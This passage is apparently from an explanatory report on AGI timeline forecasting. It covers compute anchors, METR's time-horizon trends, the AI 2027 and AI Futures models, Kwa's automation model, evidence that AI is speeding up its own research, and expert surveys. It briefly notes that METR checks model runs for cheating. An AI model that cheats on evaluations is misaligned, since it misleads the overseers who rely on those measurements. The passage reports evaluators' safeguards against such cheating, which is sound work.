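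However, the slowdown does not explain a tail beyond 2100, because in the third column almost no probability remains after 2050. The tail is long only if growth slows much further, AGI needs much more computing power, or there is some probability that scaling never works, as in the last column.

The two FLOP figures must also be based on algorithms from the same year. Cotra's anchors are based on 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who compares the uncorrected 2025 figure with Cotra's anchors underestimates the available computing power by two orders of magnitude, or about two years of growth at the fast rate.

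### Objections

Critics have found the evolution anchor the easiest to attack. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the computation inside individual worms has no bearing on how people evolved, and that a method that allows such a number deserves little trust elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This defends the median quite well, but it defends the figure for 2100 less well because no other anchor offsets the evolution anchor there.

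*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, mainly criticised Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of drawing on many anchors. How a forecaster combines the anchors makes a large difference. For example, two estimates of the requirement might be 10³² and 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, the combined estimate is 10³⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.1 orders, and the chance that the requirement is below 10³⁰ is 1%. If they are rival theories with equal weight, the combined estimate is still 10³⁵, but the standard deviation is 4.2 orders and the chance is 13%. Cotra treats her anchors as rivals. This seems right, since a child's learning and the whole of evolution are hardly measurements of the same quantity, but it makes the early dates depend heavily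 on weights that she chose by intuition.

Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but argues in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on plausible dates. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but a limit derived from the brain can still move in an unexpected direction. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers can train equally capable language models with less computing power by making them smaller and using more data. Cotra's method fixes the model's size based on the brain, so the finding raised her estimate of the data required and pushed the date later. Readers of her update objected that a more efficient way to train AI should bring the date closer. They were surely right unless AGI needs a brain-sized network.

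A single number for compute also doesn't show how developers use it. Since 2024 they have obtained large gains from test-time compute, letting a trained model work longer on each problem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* credits much of the recent speed-up to this and says that it changed the scaling relationship Cotra relied on. A commenter there replies that the gains are limited because the extra running costs soon exceed a human's wages. Both claims can be true of different tasks, which is a problem for any model with one threshold. If an algorithm multiplies the value of compute by ten in mathematics and by two in managing a project, there is no single amount of effective compute to compare with the requirement for AGI.

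Scaling may also never be enough, for instance if training cannot find the right settings in a very large network however long it runs. Cotra gave this only a 10% chance because the evolution anchor allows for so much computation. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animal brains used in one second of evolution at the time when the most capable animals were something like tiny jellyfish, yet it played StarCraft II well. The comparison shows that training can beat evolution at a narrow task with clear feedback, but it is weaker evidence about work in which feedback is slow or ambiguous.

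Continued scaling will test this assumption. The example with 20% set aside gives that probability to the possibility that no amount of compute is enough. If effective compute reaches 5 × 10³⁴ in 2035 and AGI has not arrived, the probability rises to 47%.

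## Extrapolating measured progress to automated AI research

Forecasters can measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend, instead of estimating how much computing power AGI requires. The trend they rely on most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They usually use it to predict when AI research will be automated, rather than to predict AGI directly. METR's tasks are mostly programming, which is a large part of AI research, and automating this research might make every later milestone arrive sooner.

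### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs the AI six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results:

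P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the task's length, *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives ½ when *t* = *h*. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, which is shorter. It then plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

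A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

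In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

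The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for the period since 2024, so the change of tasks alone made recent progress look about a fifth faster. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a mistake in the curve fitting, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

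By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Estimating the horizon with a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, so once a model passes nearly everything, the result depends on a handful of tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

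METR published its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

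### Extending the line by hand

As an illustration, going from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to a work-year of 2,000 hours would require a 167-fold increase, or log₂ 167 = 7.4 doublings. At four months each, the doublings would take about two and a half years. The table adds two other targets and two other doubling times.

| Target horizon | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 196 days each |
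|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | mid-2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | November 2031 |

Errors in the starting horizon have little effect on the forecast. If the true figure in February were 6 hours instead of 12, every date would be only one doubling time later. The doubling time and the target horizon matter much more. The target is a judgement, because no experiment has shown how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a programmer.

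The 89-day rate seems too fast to extend for long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI, so lengthening the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the trend since 2024 includes some of this easier range.

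The other consideration is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies began to scale it up rapidly around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will take up a sizeable share of training compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. Kokotajlo has also attributed the speed-up since 2024 to the scaling of reinforcement learning.

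### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a more elaborate extrapolation with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.

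The dispute over the model is mostly about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% weight, slower growth 10%, and faster-than-exponential growth the other 45%. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take:

*T* × (1 − *dⁿ*) / (1 − *d*)

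With *T* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the model. One complaint was that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Getting from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 16 doublings, or 37 months by the formula. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only 8 months. Under exponential growth, the same change would add more than 13 years. titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of only a few months.

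The critique also exposed a programming error. In the model, AI speeds up its own development by a factor that rises from 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 with a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant the excess over 1 to grow by a constant ratio, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied the ratio to the whole factor, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The error made the speed-up come sooner than intended. It also implied a factor below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down.

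In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters admitted the error. Fixing it moved Lifland's median by 9 months. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters also agreed that many curves fit the data.

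However, they defended faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that METR defines a task's length by how long a person takes. By that definition, AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. They add that very long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so AI that can manage a 1,000-year project needs to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes a lot of new specialised knowledge.

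They replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. This is reasonable, but the date still depends on *d*, which the data barely constrain. With *T* at 4.5 months, the time to an infinite horizon is 45 months if *d* is 0.90 and 90 months if *d* is 0.95. Lifland later chose a median of 0.92, partly by estimating how hard various doublings would be before he knew what his estimates implied. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the trend's shape and the wide disagreement about what horizon a superhuman coder needs. He also expects METR's success curves to fall off less steeply with task length as AI gets better at long projects, but said this did not seem to be happening yet.

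Some critics who reject the growth curve still think the modeling is useful. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, defends the use of imperfect models, even though its author had set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. Lifland and his colleagues similarly argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

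### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced this work in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the date. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if chip supplies or investment slow down, and faster if AI speeds up research. The model's simulation runs through three stages.

| Stage | What AI takes over | Milestone at the end | What sets the pace |
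|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Automated coder | Growth of the time horizon, the horizon required, computing power and staff |
| 2 | "Research taste": choosing directions and experiments, and learning from results | Superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete | Computing power for experiments, and how quickly AI's taste improves |
| 3 | Its own further improvement | Superintelligence, as far above the best people as twice their lead over the median professional | Whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find |

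In the simulation, an automated coder has arrived when a company could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the company's computing power to do this. In all three stages, as in Davidson's takeoff model, better AI speeds up the research that raises effective compute. That research also needs computing power for experiments.

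With every parameter set to Lifland's median, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 in the new model, about five years later than in the old one. About two of those years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, mainly because the old model left out diminishing returns to software research. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, including computing power for experiments added another, and changes to other parameters made up the rest.

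Both forecasters then adjusted the output by hand. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his output, which gave medians of 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman AI researcher. The shape of the curve mattered as much as before. Switching to exponential growth would have moved Kokotajlo's unadjusted date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed that the horizon doubles every four months.

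In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, after METR's new tasks and newly tested models both pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

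Kokotajlo says he is nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and he checks it against a cruder trend in revenue. Frontier AI companies had revenue of around $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the whole world's output, around the end of 2031. He would prefer to use the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, but at the end of 2025 nobody had measured that regularly enough to extrapolate from.

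### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thought the AI Futures Model depended far too much on the time horizon. Changing the assumption about how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he dropped the time horizon and cut the number of parameters from 33 to 8.

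He starts with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Suppose that AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks in AI research and does them so quickly that they take almost no time. People then have only the other 1 − *f* to do, so:

speed-up = 1/(1 − *f*)

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, but the remaining 10% prevents any further gain. Kwa applies this to human labour *L*, which spreads itself over the tasks that AI can't yet do. His model has two equations:

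d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

*S* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *C* is computing power, so *C* × *S* is effective compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute to research, and β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last. In the second equation, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 without reaching either. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows.

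| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| *f* in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| *L* | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| *C* | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

The second equation is easier to use in the form *f*/(1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S*/*E*)ᵛ. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the left-hand side from 1 to 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*). If, for illustration, 1/*v* = 3, that factor is 99³, or about 970,000. At Kwa's 2026 rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so this growth would take ln 970,000 ÷ ln 13, or about 5.4 years.

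| Share of tasks automated | Speed-up of human labour | Years after 50%, at 13-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.1 |

If AI could do half the tasks in January 2026, this extrapolation puts 99% automation in mid-2031. If it could do a quarter, the date is about 15 months later. In Kwa's simulations, automation raises the growth rate, while diminishing returns and scarcer computing power lower it. The median date in these simulations is in 2032.

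The result changes most with β and 1/*v*. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and Kwa found that only a high β together with slow automation pushes it beyond 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim for a model that took him about 15 hours and uses ranges he calls educated guesses. Nobody knows what share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026, and 1/*v* depends on how that share changes as AI improves, which is even harder to measure. Kwa also doubts that he could test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little research before 2025.

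### Can software progress feed itself?

Software-only acceleration means AI speeding up AI research through better algorithms, without much more computing hardware. If it happens, AI could go from automating research to superintelligence within months. Otherwise, progress after automation still depends on how quickly companies can build data centres.

Holding *L* and *C* fixed in Kwa's equations tests this. A 1% rise in *S* then speeds up software growth by at most α × *v* percent through automation, and slows it by β percent because the next improvement is harder. In Kwa's ranges, α × *v* is at most 0.35/1.5 ≈ 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so software growth always slows down when hardware is fixed, even when AI can do 99.9% of the tasks. His 2032 date requires computing power to keep growing, but not software-only acceleration.

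Kwa deliberately left out research taste, which the AI Futures Project expects to drive acceleration. Better taste gets more out of each experiment and so makes up for a shortage of computing power. The group calculates the ratio between the time one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes and the time the previous doubling took, counting only improvements in taste. A ratio below 1 means that doublings get faster. In *AI 2027* the ratio was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, all later ones together then take another two years and four months. In the new model with Lifland's parameters, the median ratio is 1.2, and ten doublings would take 26 years if the first again takes a year. The ratio is below 1 in 38% of simulations.

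So even in the group's model, taste alone usually fails to set off an explosion, though growing computing power and automated coding also contribute to progress. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out how AI might speed up chip production and the wider economy.

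Kokotajlo argues that much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, could automate nearly all AI research. He takes seriously two weaknesses of today's AI: it can't keep learning on the job, and it needs enormous amounts of data. But he thinks AI research could speed up dramatically without solving either, and that the faster research would then solve both.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who previously worked at Epoch AI, doubts both parts of this argument. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Because the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments grew together in the past, we can't tell from the record how much progress a thousand times as many researchers would make with the same computing power. He also thinks research jobs involve many skills besides reasoning and coding, at which AI excels.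 Erdil's first point corresponds to a low α in Kwa's equations. If α is 0.2, multiplying labour by 100 raises research output only 2.5-fold.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from August to October with access to staff, computing records and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speedup was 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain.

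If 80% of a doubling in speed comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Kwa's settings the gain is smaller. With half the tasks automated and labour's share at the top of his range, AI multiplies research output by only 2^0.35, or about 1.27. Either AI took over many more tasks during 2026, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or the real gain is smaller than the gain measured on benchmarks.

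METR raised the last possibility, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also noted that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Outsiders can't judge how serious these problems are because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The remaining evidence shows that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and seldom left it to work alone. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because the employees had put little effort into them and one person's time savings don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

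Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), takes the study as confirmation that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will keep compounding. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

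In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite view from data on real work. He compares the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that forecasters projected. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the gap to evaluators choosing benchmark tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, whereas real research is messier.

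These findings are less contradictory than they look. METR's study measures how quickly models improve on well-defined tasks, while Naam's comparison measures the length of the real tasks they can finish. Models could improve twice as fast on well-defined tasks and still struggle to finish longer real ones, as METR's experiment with AI-designed evaluations suggests. The findings also draw on data from different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has the best evidence of acceleration, because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore know less about Anthropic's real tasks than about those of the other companies.

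The speed-up estimates for Anthropic also don't yet form the kind of trend Kokotajlo wanted to extrapolate. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, that for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's study gave 1.9. These figures aren't directly comparable, because METR explained that its figure was higher than Haiku's because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

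## Asking researchers, forecasters and markets

Models of computing power and time horizons leave out whatever their builders did not think to measure. People can consider any kind of evidence, so other forecasts come from asking AI researchers and experienced forecasters, or from inferring investors' beliefs from market prices. The answers vary with who replies and how the organisers word the question, sometimes by more than half a century.

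### Turning three answers into a curve

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40.

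To fill in the years between the three points, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The probability density for an event *t* years after the survey is:

f(*t*) = *t*ᵏ⁻¹ e^(−*t*/θ) / (Γ(*k*) θᵏ)

Here *k* sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) makes the total probability equal 1. The curve starts on the day of the survey and has a long tail to the right. Fitting it means choosing the *k* and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve's cumulative probabilities and the respondent's.

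The gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so the fitted curve usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma distribution with curves that match every answer exactly, the overall result hardly changed.

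The method of averaging matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year and report the year in which that mean reaches 50%. A minority who consider the event very remote can make that year much later. If 40% of respondents see almost no chance of the event in the next hundred years, the mean reaches 50% only when the other 60% average 83%. Adamczewski used the median respondent's probability instead, which gives a narrower distribution, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

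### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. The dates in the table are for a 50% chance. Those for the latest round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

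| Survey year | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same fourteen months, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers apparently changed their minds far more about the distant future than about the next decade. A long-range date that moves this much while near-term expectations change so little is a weak guide to when HLMI will arrive.

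The two ways of asking also produced very different dates. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate. Answers about single occupations differed in the same way. The median answer from people given fixed years was a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85% of those given fixed probabilities put the 50% chance in that year or earlier.

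### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task and full automation of labour covers every occupation, so respondents' forecast dates for the two should be close. Deployment can't explain the gap between those dates, because both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that full automation requires deployment.

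Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have made the same mistake, or may not have thought of physical work until the question mentioned jobs. They also point to two other differences between the questions, but say they don't know what causes the gap.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. This can hardly explain most of it. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, the probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the probability of full automation reaches only 20% by 2051. If fear of disruption caused the whole difference, respondents would have to think that war or another disaster had about a 60% chance of preventing automation that science would otherwise have made possible by 2051.

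The other difference is what respondents did just before answering. The group that forecast full automation began by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common type of answer was computing and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77. People who have just thought about the hardest parts of a job they know well will probably give a later date than people who have just read the words "every task". This seems the most likely explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking half of the respondents the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question. The answers are also a reason to doubt these researchers' judgement about which work is hard to automate, since software is one of the first fields where AI does a large share of the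 work.

Changing the definition can have surprisingly little effect by comparison. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used an easier definition of HLMI, in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by about 2060, almost the same as the 2061 and 2060 that AI Impacts got with a definition covering every task. They seem to have answered a general question about human-level AI, with little attention to the threshold.

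Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the gap between the two dates the strangest part of the 2023 results. He asked whether researchers really expect to have machines that do everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave them unused for generations. The dates together do imply something like that, which is a good reason not to treat them as forecasts of two successive events.

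Adamczewski treats the 2023 survey's questions about automating all tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and all occupations as two ways of asking the same thing, and pools the answers with equal weight. The median respondent gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He pools the answers partly to stop people from choosing the date they prefer. Of seven papers he found that quoted either date from the survey, six gave only the one for HLMI. Pooling helps with that, but 2073 is a compromise between groups who disagree completely. Many respondents gave full automation by 2080 or 2100 a chance near zero, and many others gave it a chance near 100%. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled answers runs from 1% to 60%.

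### Who answers

In 2016, 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. The share fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. But comparing groups by country or seniority can't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond.

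AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have published at six leading venues. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. These staff may think differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI.

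Samples can also be skewed in the other direction. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

Researchers in a more recent poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech, a Romanian technology site, reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. Of these, 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. However, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The system did not have to do every task or cost less than a person. The answers were also not very consistent, since 52% of respondents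 said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters with good records on other subjects may do better than AI researchers, whose expertise is in building AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts together for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline questions with the institute, gives these median forecasts of the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists.

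| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on the subject | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The numbers of forecasters are small because most participants skipped the question. The forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The outcome also depends partly on Bostrom, who could change his standards, refuse to comment or die before 2100.

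After the tournament, the institute asked a larger group of participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined this time as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%, well below the 20.5% chance they had given that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. The stricter definition could explain the lower figure, but it can't explain the answers about transformative AI. The institute defined this as growth that takes world output at least 15% above the highest level of any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The superforecasters' median chance was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the experts' was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. An event can't be less likely by a later date, so at least some participants gave inconsistent answers when the question used a different label. They may have been less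 careful in the follow-up survey because they had no reward for accuracy and did not discuss their answers.

### The expert panel of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

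Multiplying each of these probabilities by 0.8 gives only an approximate unconditional probability, because the institute published the medians of two separate answers.

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
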